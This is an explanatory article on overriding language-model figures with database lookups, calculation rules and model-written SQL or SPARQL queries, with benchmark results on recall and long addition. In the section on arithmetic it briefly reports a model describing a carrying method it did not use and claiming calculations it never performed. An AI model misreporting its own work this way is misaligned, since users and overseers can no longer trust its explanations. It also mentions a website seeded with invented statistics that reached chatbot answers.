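# Correcting Language Model Answers with Database Lookups and Calculation Rules

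## How a dialogue model comes to state a fact, and how outside software can override it

A dialogue model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that answers users in conversation by predicting text one piece at a time. Its answers often include figures, such as populations, prices, dates and the results of sums, and some of these are wrong even though the sentences read as smoothly as correct ones. One remedy is to take the facts from a database and do the arithmetic with ordinary software, leaving the model to supply the wording. Databases and calculators are well understood, but connecting them to a system that produces free text is harder, and most of the research on the subject concerns that connection.

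### One token at a time

The pieces are called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the question and whatever text it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

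P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that real text scores high on this measure. The formula has no term for truth. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the objective rewards a plausible continuation, and when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks confident.

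Suppose a user asks for the population of a country with 51.2 million people. The model produces "The population is about" and then needs a next token. If the training text gave the current figure many times, an older figure of 47 million a few times, and a neighbouring country's figure close by, "51" can get most of the probability, and the answer comes out right. What a model can recall from its trained weights alone, with no outside source, is its parametric memory. If the training text hardly mentioned the country, the probability spreads over many numbers of a sensible size, and the program still picks one because a number is what fits at that point in the sentence. The user sees the same kind of sentence in both cases, but doesn't see the probabilities, which might have hinted at the difference.

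A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's source does not support. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, stress that invented content is as fluent as accurate content, so readers cannot tell them apart by style. Asking the same question again sometimes exposes a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for the birthday of one of the researchers, all wrong. The chatbot would have repeated a well-remembered date, but a model can also repeat a wrong one, so asking again catches only some guesses.

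Birthdays are a good example because they are arbitrary. Spelling follows rules, and larger models stop making spelling mistakes, but a model cannot work out a birthday from other text if that birthday appeared too rarely in training. Training text also doesn't label statements as true or false. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that uses concepts which do not exist, cites several earlier studies for the general pattern that models are more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer it is in the training data. Many statistics are as arbitrary as birthdays and also change every year.

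Developers train models to answer "I don't know", but with limited success. OpenAI attributes this to incentives. A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for abstaining, while a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declined to answer by default, and that internal signals for a familiar name switched this default off. Sometimes the model recognized a person's name but knew nothing else about them, and it then made something up. The same error may occur with a country whose name appears often in training data but whose latest census rarely does.

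Arithmetic raises a different problem. "What is its population density?" requires dividing 51,200,000 by 98,000, which gives 522.4 people per square kilometre. Claude 3.5 Haiku has no built-in calculator, and Anthropic's researchers traced how it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another settled the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Written working therefore doesn't prove that a calculation took place. Models have improved a great deal since, and a strong one in late 2026 would very probably get the population density right unaided, but it would still be using a method that nobody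 wrote down and nobody can check line by line.

### What a database and a formula do differently

A structured database keeps facts in fixed fields that a program can query exactly. A row for the invented country might hold the place (the country), the measure (total population), the year (2025) and the value (51,200,000). A knowledge graph is a structured database that stores facts as links between things, such as a country, the relation "capital" and a city. A lookup fetches a stored value with a formal query. A lookup for the row above returns 51,200,000 every time, and a lookup for a row that does not exist returns nothing. Software can detect that gap, whereas a language model tends to fill its gaps with text. A source's coverage is the share of questions or figures for which it returns a value. When the census office publishes a new count, someone changes one row, and the model needs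 no retraining.

A calculation rule is an explicit formula or scoring table that ordinary software runs to produce a result. Here the rule is density = population ÷ area. The software always follows the same steps, so any mistake must come from the inputs or the choice of rule. For example, someone can easily enter the area in square miles by accident, and the rule will then return about 1,353 every time.

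Finding the population therefore takes one lookup, while finding the density takes two lookups and a division. A third question, "Is it overcrowded?", has no stored or computable answer. Software could report that 522.4 people per square kilometre exceeds a threshold of, say, 400, but choosing the threshold would itself be the judgement, and people who care about housing, farmland or water would each choose a different one. Software can supply the density, but whether it amounts to overcrowding remains a matter of argument.

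An answer that exactly matches its source can still be false. If the database still holds a population of 47 million from an old census, a model that repeats it is faithful, meaning that its answer agrees with its source, but wrong about the country. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a model names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be accurate but is not in the reference text. Software can test faithfulness by comparing two numbers, but the people who maintain the source have to judge whether it is reliable.

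### Before, during and after the writing

An override replaces the value the model wrote, or would have written, with a looked-up or computed one. Software can do this at three points, and Alansari and Luqman sort retrieval methods the same way.

Outside software can act before the model starts writing. For a question about a country's population, the software fetches the matching database row and adds it to the model's input along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the retrieved material can be text as well as database rows. With "51.2 million" already in its input, the model is far more likely to produce "51" and to write the rest of the sentence to fit that value. The method has two weaknesses. The software has to predict what information the answer will need, and the model still writes the figure itself, so it can write a different one.

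Software can also act while the model is writing its answer, usually through a tool call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, outside software carries it out, and the model continues from the result. For the density question, a model could request the population, then the area, then the division. In a variant called retrieval-interleaved generation (RIG), which Google researchers tried with the public statistics in Data Commons, the model writes a database question beside each figure it states, so that software can check or replace the figure. In both cases, the request can fit the exact point the answer has reached. But if the model states a number from memory without making a request, the software can't correct it.

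Finally, software can correct the answer after the model has written it, by finding the numbers in the text, comparing them with stored or computed values and replacing the wrong ones. This works with any model and lets the software determine every figure it recognises. But the software must first work out what each number describes, which is not always clear from free text. A corrected number can also contradict the words around it, as when 522.4 replaces 52 in "thinly populated, with 52 people per square kilometre".

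### From the first neural chat models to tool calls

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict the next line from the previous one. Unlike earlier systems, it used no hand-written rules, and it had no separate store of facts. It replied sensibly to many questions, but it answered "lawyer" when asked its job and "doctor" when asked what it did. It also said that a spider has three legs, that two plus two is four, and that ten minus two is seventy-two. The two arithmetic answers are roughly what one would expect of a model that had read the first sum many times but could not subtract. Vinyals and Le listed the lack of any means to ensure consistency and general world knowledge among the model's limitations.

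Le, Dymetman and Renders (2016), in *LSTM-based Mixture-of-Experts for Knowledge-Aware Dialogues*, set out to win back what the older systems had been good at, exact facts from a knowledge base. Their material was 165,000 support chats about mobile phones and a store of device facts, such as the camera resolution of an iPhone 5. One network, the chat model, learned the conversation. Another learned to turn a question into a device and an attribute, and then took the value from the store, so that it never had to memorise the value itself. At each word the system blended the two:

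p(word) = α × p_chat(word) + (1 − α) × p_knowledge(word)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, came from the chat model's internal state and was meant to fall where a stored value belonged, so the system could correct an answer token by token as it was written. Le and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On numbers it fell from 75.8 to 46.8. Over all tokens it rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.4, because numbers made up only 6.7% of the text and the knowledge component also took a little probability away from ordinary words. A perplexity of 46.8 means the correct number typically got only about a 2% probability, though the average included numbers unrelated to device facts. No human judged the answers, so any gain in usefulness is unmeasured.

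Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, used text instead of database fields. Their system retrieved customers' tips about restaurants and shops before it replied, and human judges found the replies more informative. They noted that these "facts" were snippets anyone could have written and could be subjective or inaccurate, which makes them a reasonable basis for recommending a dish but a poor one for stating a population. The Hybrid Code Networks of Jason Williams, Kavosh Asadi and Geoffrey Zweig (2017) let developers write part of the dialogue system as ordinary code. They pointed out that sorting a list of database results takes a few lines of code, while a network might need thousands of example dialogues to learn it.

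*Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that used calculation to help write basketball headlines from tables of scores. Before any writing, ordinary code subtracted the scores and found the highest value in each column, and the network received the results along with the table. The subtraction mattered for words as well as numbers, because "edge" suits a one-point win and "rout" does not. A comparison network without these operations received the correct scores, 114 and 111, but still produced a headline in which the Nets beat the Nets 111–111. In a human check of 50 headlines, the number of statements per headline that contradicted a figure in the table fell from 0.44 to 0.04. On longer game reports it fell only from 3.75 to 2.24, so many figures were still wrong even though the input contained the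 right ones. Nie and colleagues also describe a 2017 system for stock-market comments that filled in numbers by arithmetic after the text was complete.

Each of these systems used a network trained around one database or one pair of operations. Tool calling is more general, because the model can request any function that a developer describes to it. The model writes a structured request, the developer's code or the provider's servers run it, and the result returns to the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a weather function returns 25 degrees for Paris and the model turns that into a sentence. A population lookup or a density formula can be called in the same way.

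Tool calls are now the usual way for outside software to correct a model's answers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads in 30 days of the software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), calls through the protocol from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August. Those counts include calendar and chat tools as well as databases, so they show how common tool calls have become but are weak evidence of how many figures the calls correct. Sharpton and colleagues, who treat tools as the default in the assistants researchers use, caution that tools move errors to new places. If a user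 asks for a country's population density and the model requests the capital's population, the lookup and the division both succeed but the density is wrong.

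## How often unaided models get figures and sums wrong

Whether a database connection is worth building depends on how often a model makes mistakes without one. A single error rate is a poor guide to this. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major AI models failed financial questions in 57% of cases. But a financial question may call for a remembered price, a sum or a piece of advice, and a lookup would help only with the price. Recall and arithmetic errors have different causes and rates, and both rates have changed quickly, so each figure below includes its model and date.

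### Growth rates for seven countries

*StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), tested whether ChatGPT could supply economic growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. These rates are among the most widely reprinted statistics. The prompt asked for a table of the rates for 2018 to 2025 from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, a regular IMF report. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the procedure and results. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the researchers entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, 17% when they entered it ten times in separate conversations, and 14% when they entered it five times in a conversation with the publication loaded.

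Those percentages cannot be shares of whole tables, because ten tables marked right or wrong would give a multiple of 10%, and five would give a multiple of 20%. They are probably shares of single figures, of which each table has 56 (seven countries times eight years). If so, someone who opened a new conversation got nine or ten correct figures out of 56. The IMF's summary of the paper does not give the version of ChatGPT or the rule for calling an answer correct. If only exact matches counted, a rate that was off by a tenth of a point was marked wrong, although many readers would not mind the difference.

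The drop from 34% to 17% is probably due to the set-up. Within one conversation, earlier tables stay in the model's input and can influence later ones, so the ten answers are not independent, and one good early table may improve the rest. Separate conversations are closer to what ten different users would see.

Tebrake and colleagues worry most about how plausible the wrong figures look, and call them "dangerously 'reasonable'". *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) gives an example in which the answer was a debt figure of 117.1, while the actual values were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The wrong number lies between the two right ones, so a reader with a rough idea of the debt would accept it.

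### Why loading the document did not help

The lowest score, 14%, came when the model's input already included the right source document. With only five prompts, 14% and 17% are too close to show that the document did harm, but including it did not fix the model's errors.

A database lookup for one of these figures specifies, for instance, Canada, real growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and 2021, and returns the one matching cell. When a publication is loaded instead, the model receives it as a long sequence of tokens. Some products first split the document into passages and pass on only those that resemble the question, so the right table may never reach the model. If it does, the column headings can be hundreds of tokens away from the numbers. The model has to work out which position in the row stands for 2021 and distinguish growth from similar measures in neighbouring rows. It then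 writes the digits itself, and may still give a figure it learned in training from an older edition. It has to do this 56 times to fill the table.

A Data Stewards commentary on the IMF paper draws the same distinction. Spreadsheets and static tables suit human readers, whereas an API, which lets programs send queries, returns the exact published figure. The commentary also warns that if the descriptions attached to each series lack detail, a system may take "inflation" to mean whichever indicator is easiest to find, a risk that applies to databases too. Tebrake's slides show that a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 could lead to any of twenty providers, including the World Bank, Eurostat and Bloomberg, and to several measures that differ from one another. The IMF's own tool, StatGPT, uses a language model to write the query and takes the figure from the official source.

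### One question about 1973

The Market Research Society, a British professional body, tried a more obscure statistic. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They ran the tests on 4 and 5 June 2025 and took the figures of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct. These are some of the answers:

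| Source of the answer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS (correct) | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama offline, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama offline, second run | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

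ChatGPT gave an answer that was close but wrong, then refused to answer when the researchers asked again. Perplexity's figures changed on every run. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures.

Meta's Llama model, run without web access, relied on its parametric memory. It produced sixteen figures over four runs, and none was correct. Three of its four values for the first quarter were negative, although the economy grew by 4.9%. The model was guessing, as one would expect for such a rare statistic.

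The tools with web access had a different problem. Nellis told Research Live, in *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, that their errors came mainly from a search algorithm that selected old pages with out-of-date figures. The ONS had apparently revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 between 2018 and 2025, and two ONS pages showed different numbers for what looked like the same measure. A chatbot that copied the older page would have given an official figure that was out of date.

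Nellis and Furness asked one question a handful of times, so their test illustrates how errors arise but is too small to estimate an error rate. The products also changed quickly. Google's chatbot and its search summary disagreed in the summer but gave matching answers when the researchers checked again in September 2025.

More recent evidence shows that stale and unreliable pages remain a problem. For ten weeks in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or stated a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Search tools can also pick up invented figures. Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), a first-hand account, describes a website that its creator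 filled with 50,000 invented statistics to see how AI search engines would treat them. Seven months later, some had appeared in ChatGPT's answers, a bank's research note and an academic article.

### What current models remember

Benchmarks of recall test models without search, using questions with short, checkable answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one made of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer is not penalized. A score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

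In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0 on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 earlier in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra took first place with 44 after its release in September. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 still reaches 67, with 79% of its answers correct.

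If Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 answers in 100 right and has a net score of 67, roughly 12 are wrong and the remaining 9 are partial answers or refusals. It therefore gave false answers to about 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right, or more than half. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, because it nearly always declines or answers only partly when it cannot answer correctly. Models can lower their rate by declining to answer, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest at 8%, so a low rate is of little use to a user without the model's accuracy.

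How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the request is worded. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a set of 1,000 short factual questions, of which 19% have a number as the answer and 22% a date. When Epoch asked the questions with no added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that the exercise was "a guessing game, not a test", and the average share of refusals fell from 15% to under 1%. Someone who asks a chatbot for its best estimate may unintentionally reduce refusals in the same way.

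Newer models do not always do better on this measure. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering questions without search, so it gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of Anthropic's hardest factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

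Everyday requests are easier than these benchmarks, and models make fewer errors on them. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, whose responses contained incorrect information 10.9% of the time with browsing off and 5.8% with browsing on.

The IMF and Market Research Society results are therefore out of date as a measure of current chatbots, since scores rose from about 0 to 67 within a year on questions that had become harder. This rise doesn't give a new error rate for a table of 56 growth rates, because none of these benchmarks includes such a table. At a 12% error rate, a model would get about seven of the 56 figures wrong.

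### Adding long numbers

Models fail to recall facts because the facts are rare or have changed, but an addition question contains everything needed to answer it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested models on addition. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers and sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer.", for a total of 10,000 sums per model. The marking was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that included the correct number. Other wordings of the prompt did not produce significantly better results.

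The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Every model that could not run code fell well below full accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most were already wrong noticeably often at 20 digits. Accuracy fell unevenly, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones.

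Two kinds of mistake account for most of the failures. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5,679,006. To avoid counting coincidences, Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a misalignment error only if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum.

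The other kind is a close carry error, which occurs when a column of digits adds up to 9 or 10, counting any carry from the right. A total of 10 carries a 1 to the next column and a total of 9 carries nothing, so being off by one changes the digit to the left. An answer to 11 + 19 that begins with a 2 contains this error, and so does an answer to 10 + 19 that begins with a 3. Schoolbook addition starts from the right, so each carry is known before it is needed, but a model writes the leftmost digit first and must settle the carry before writing the columns that produce it. Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku found one path that estimates the rough size of a total. This suggests why totals of 9 and 10 are error-prone, since a rough estimate cannot reliably separate them.

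| Model | Share of its errors that were misalignments or close carries | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

These percentages are shares of the mistakes and don't measure how often a model was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 92.4% means that its errors were easy to classify. The raw counts give a rough idea of the overall error rate. Seven systems did 10,000 sums each, and the two kinds of error together spoiled 17,971 of the 70,000 answers, or more than a quarter. However, half of the sums involved numbers of more than 50 digits, which few people ask a chatbot to add.

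The token column helps to explain the misalignments. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so a 20-digit number becomes six full tokens and one two-digit token. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they typically did so by three places, the width of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models misaligned them by one. The models that use one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so one-digit tokens are not a remedy.

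### How small slips add up

Close carry errors behave much like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, and a sum contains n of them. The model must get through all n, so the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model slips on 2% of borderline carries (p = 2%), its chance of getting a sum with ten of them right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Two random digits add up to 9 or 10 in 19 cases out of 100, so roughly one column in five is borderline, and adding numbers of about 50 digits involves ten such columns. At ten digits there are about two, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 96%. To be right 99% of the time at 50 digits, the model would need a slip rate of about 0.1% per carry, twenty times lower.

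Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, so agreement on that rate is not evidence for the formula. They therefore tested it on where the first slip occurred. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through i carries and then failing is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed positions often followed this curve closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several other models were less likely to slip at the last carry than the formula predicts.

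The models tested in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them, so its accuracy figures should not be applied to current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. However, a high score in advanced mathematics is only indirect evidence about long addition, because AI systems had already won olympiad medals when Bie and colleagues found these errors.

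The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly with length. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the adding. It still made some errors, either because it did not run code or because it miscopied the result into its answer.

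## Turning a question into a database query

Before a database can return a country's population, software has to work out which row a sentence refers to. A program that adds two numbers doesn't need this step because it already has its inputs. Most current systems leave the step to a language model, so the model can still choose the wrong figure, even though it no longer writes the figure itself.

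### From a sentence to a row

Suppose a user asks for the population of the invented country with 51.2 million people. The model picks out up to four parts of the question: the subject, the measure, the period, and any operation on the values, such as a maximum, count or average. Here the subject is the country and the measure is population. The user gave no period, so they presumably want the latest year, and they asked for no operation.

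Each part then has to become a database identifier. Several places can share a name and one place can have several spellings, so a statistical database might store the country under the code C042. Population might be POP_TOTAL, next to POP_URBAN and POP_WORKING_AGE. Software usually finds candidates by comparing the user's words with the names and descriptions of the stored series, and the model chooses among the closest matches. A model can also write an identifier from memory, which often works for a famous public database, but elsewhere the model may write a code that doesn't exist.

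With the identifiers settled, the model writes the query. In SQL, the standard language for querying tables, it could look like this:

```sql
SELECT value, unit, year, source
FROM statistics
WHERE place_id = 'C042'
  AND measure_id = 'POP_TOTAL'
  AND year = 2025;
```

The lines from WHERE onwards set the conditions each row must meet, and the SELECT line lists the fields to return. Ordinary software runs the query and gets back 51,200,000, "persons", 2025 and the name of the census office. The last step is to show the user the value with the other three fields, because a reader can check "51.2 million (census office, 2025)". A question that involves an operation, such as finding the most populous country, needs a query that leaves out the place, restricts the rows to countries, sorts them by value and keeps the top one.

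Small error rates at each step add up. If a model chose each of the place, measure, period and operation correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 89% of queries.

### Valid queries with wrong answers

A database rejects a query with a misspelled field name and returns nothing when no row fits the conditions. But if a valid query selects the wrong field, the database gives no warning, and the user receives a precise figure from a real source, but one that answers a different question.

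Ambiguous measures are a common cause of wrong queries. Suppose a country's GDP rises by 6% in current prices while prices rise by 4%. Real growth, measured in constant prices, is 1.06 ÷ 1.04 − 1, or about 1.9%. A database can hold both series under names that contain "GDP growth", and a query for either will return a result. "Inflation" is also ambiguous. For one request about growth and inflation, Tebrake's slides for statisticians list two versions of the US consumer price index, a price index for personal consumption and several GDP price indexes as candidates.

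Choosing the wrong field can produce a larger error than guessing. In the debt example from the same slides, the chatbot's figure was about 6 points below the true gross debt. A query that selected net debt would have returned an official figure that was correct to three decimals for net debt but nearly 26 points off the gross debt.

People make the same mistakes when they write queries. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 faulty queries among the reference queries that define the correct answers in a public test set of questions about DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. For the question of when Apollo 11 landed on the moon, the reference query fetched the launch date. For the question of which country has the highest population, the reference query didn't limit the search to countries, so it returned Mudikandam, a village in India whose population is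 listed as 9.2 quintillion. The model's query correctly limited the search to countries, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations because the data wrongly classes it as a country, an error that no improvement to the query would have fixed.

When a figure is revised, a query can return the wrong version because the old and new values are both official. The IMF keeps dated snapshots of its *World Economic Outlook*, such as the October 2025 edition, as separate datasets. cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, an independent tool that connects AI models to IMF data, lists these snapshots only if the request includes them. So a user checking a number from last October's report could get the current edition's number, which may differ. The *Outlook* also contains projections, so a value for a recent or future year may be a forecast, and the answer should label it as one.

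A missing row should produce no answer, but many systems try to be helpful. If the database has no population for 2025, a program or model may widen the search to the most recent year available:

```sql
  AND year <= 2025
ORDER BY year DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This returns 47 million from the old census, which would be a fine answer to "What was the population at the last count?" but is only a near match for a question about 2025. If the query did not select the year, nobody using the result can tell that the figure is not for 2025.

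Mistakes in units and totals can also go unnoticed. Many agencies publish population in thousands, so a query that returns the value without the unit can make a country of 51.2 million people appear to have 51,200. If the table has separate rows for women, men and the total, a query that adds up every row for the country counts everyone twice and returns 102.4 million. The poor descriptions that Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns about can also lead a system to use the wrong units or time frame.

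### StatGPT and the phrase "every time"

In the IMF's StatGPT, the model writes the query and the official agency's interface supplies the number. According to Tebrake, separate components called agents handle queries, knowledge requests, generic questions and searches for available datasets. The user controls the query, and so can confirm or correct the model's interpretation before relying on the result.

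Tebrake and colleagues state that this approach retrieves the exact published figure "every time", and the slides include the claim "No hallucinations". This is true in the sense that a fixed query always returns the stored value, whereas ChatGPT got the G7 growth rates right in at most 34% of cases in the IMF's test. If StatGPT's display takes the number straight from the interface, the model cannot alter it.

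The claim is much stronger if it means that users always get the figure they wanted. That depends on the model choosing the right country, series, edition and year, which a database cannot guarantee. In the debt example, the net figure of 97.594 is an exact published number but the wrong answer to a question about gross debt. The IMF's summary of the paper does not report how often StatGPT's queries matched what users meant. EPAM, the software company that developed StatGPT 2.0 with the IMF, reports that more than 100 representatives of statistical institutions evaluated it on eight public datasets, but those numbers don't measure how often the answers were right.

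In the IMF's own proposals, the weak point is the choice of series. Tebrake and colleagues call for more detailed descriptions of official data so that a query can identify a series unambiguously. Until then, they suggest that people using ordinary chatbots start with a broad prompt, settle on one dataset and only then request the figure. This way, the user makes each choice that a single question would leave to the model. Confirming the interpretation in StatGPT serves the same purpose, but it helps only users who know that gross and net debt differ.

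### How often model-written queries are right

Published accuracy figures are easier to find for research systems that query knowledge graphs. These systems usually write their queries in SPARQL. A SPARQL query lists facts as triples, such as (country, capital, city), with blanks for the database to fill.

Smeros and colleagues, at the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, built SPARQL-LLM around the way experienced people write such queries, which is to start from an example that works. The system prepares an index once, containing example questions paired with correct queries and a summary of the graph's schema, that is, which relations each type of thing can have. It then handles each question as follows:

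1. A language model splits the question into simpler ones and lists the types of thing involved. For "What is the HGNC symbol for the P68871 protein" (a question about the official short name of a gene), it produces "Find protein" and "HGNC symbol for protein", along with the types protein and gene.
2. Software finds the 20 most similar examples for each part and the 15 most similar types for each concept, and adds them to the model's input.
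3. The model writes a query.
4. A validator checks the syntax and compares each triple in the query with the schema. In the gene example, the model had used a relation called "label" on a type of thing that has none. The validator reported the error with possible replacements, and the model changed "label" to "comment".
5. The system usually reaches a query that runs within three rounds of correction. It then runs the query, and the model explains the result to the user.

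The validator works from the schema, and Smeros and colleagues say plainly that it cannot guarantee that a query has the right meaning.

They score the system by F1, which measures the overlap between the results of the generated query (G) and those of the reference query (T):

F1 = 2 × |T ∩ G| ÷ (|T| + |G|)

If the reference returns ten countries and the generated query returns ten, of which eight are the same, F1 is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. For a question with a single number as its answer, F1 is normally 1 or 0. In the 2026 edition of the TEXT2SPARQL challenge, the organisers set 50 questions about DBpedia and 50 about a company's private graph, each in two languages. SPARQL-LLM came first in all four groups, ahead of a system called ARUQULA:

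| Questions | SPARQL-LLM | ARUQULA, best version |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, English | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DBpedia, Spanish | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Company, English | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Company, German | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 59% is the relative difference between scores of 0.78 and 0.49 on the Spanish questions, and does not mean that 59% more answers were right. Part of the lead may also come from the underlying model, since SPARQL-LLM used GPT-5.2 and ARUQULA used the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. When Smeros and colleagues ran SPARQL-LLM on the 2025 questions with models of the same generation as the winners', it beat them by 24% on DBpedia. SPARQL-LLM costs at most one US cent per question, and its fastest version had a median time of 2.2 seconds on the 2025 company questions, compared with about a minute for ARUQULA.

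On the English DBpedia questions from 2025, the model could write SPARQL but often could not tell which of two similar relations the reference query used. Smeros and colleagues classified the 43 mismatches. In 22 of them, the model chose a near-duplicate of the right relation, because DBpedia stores "origin" and "place of death" under more than one name. Another 11 came from the faulty reference queries. In four, the model's query returned an extra column, such as the number of cities beside each country, which lowers F1 even though the user would not mind. None involved the syntax for sorting and picking the top result.

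Performance fell most when the example queries were removed from the system, then the schema's list of types, then the validator. The schema made little difference for DBpedia, which the model seems to partly remember from training, but for the company's graph, giving the model more of the schema led to more correct answers. An organisation with its own database should therefore expect to supply good examples and descriptions.

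SPARQL-LLM runs as a public chat service on Expasy, the institute's website for biological data. The questions there are harder than the DBpedia ones, and some of the biological queries involve ten times as many triples. On questions about UniProt, a large protein database, SPARQL-LLM's F1 was 0.414.

A later study, *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026), found a far wider gap between test questions and real ones. It gave seven models a tool for running SPARQL queries and counted only exact matches as correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 95.6% of 210 UniProt questions that a program had generated from templates, but only 11.8% of 170 questions that people had written. The human-written questions came from the same published collection as the UniProt questions used for SPARQL-LLM, but Sonnet's score is not comparable with SPARQL-LLM's F1 score, because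 F1 gives partial credit and Sonnet had no example queries.

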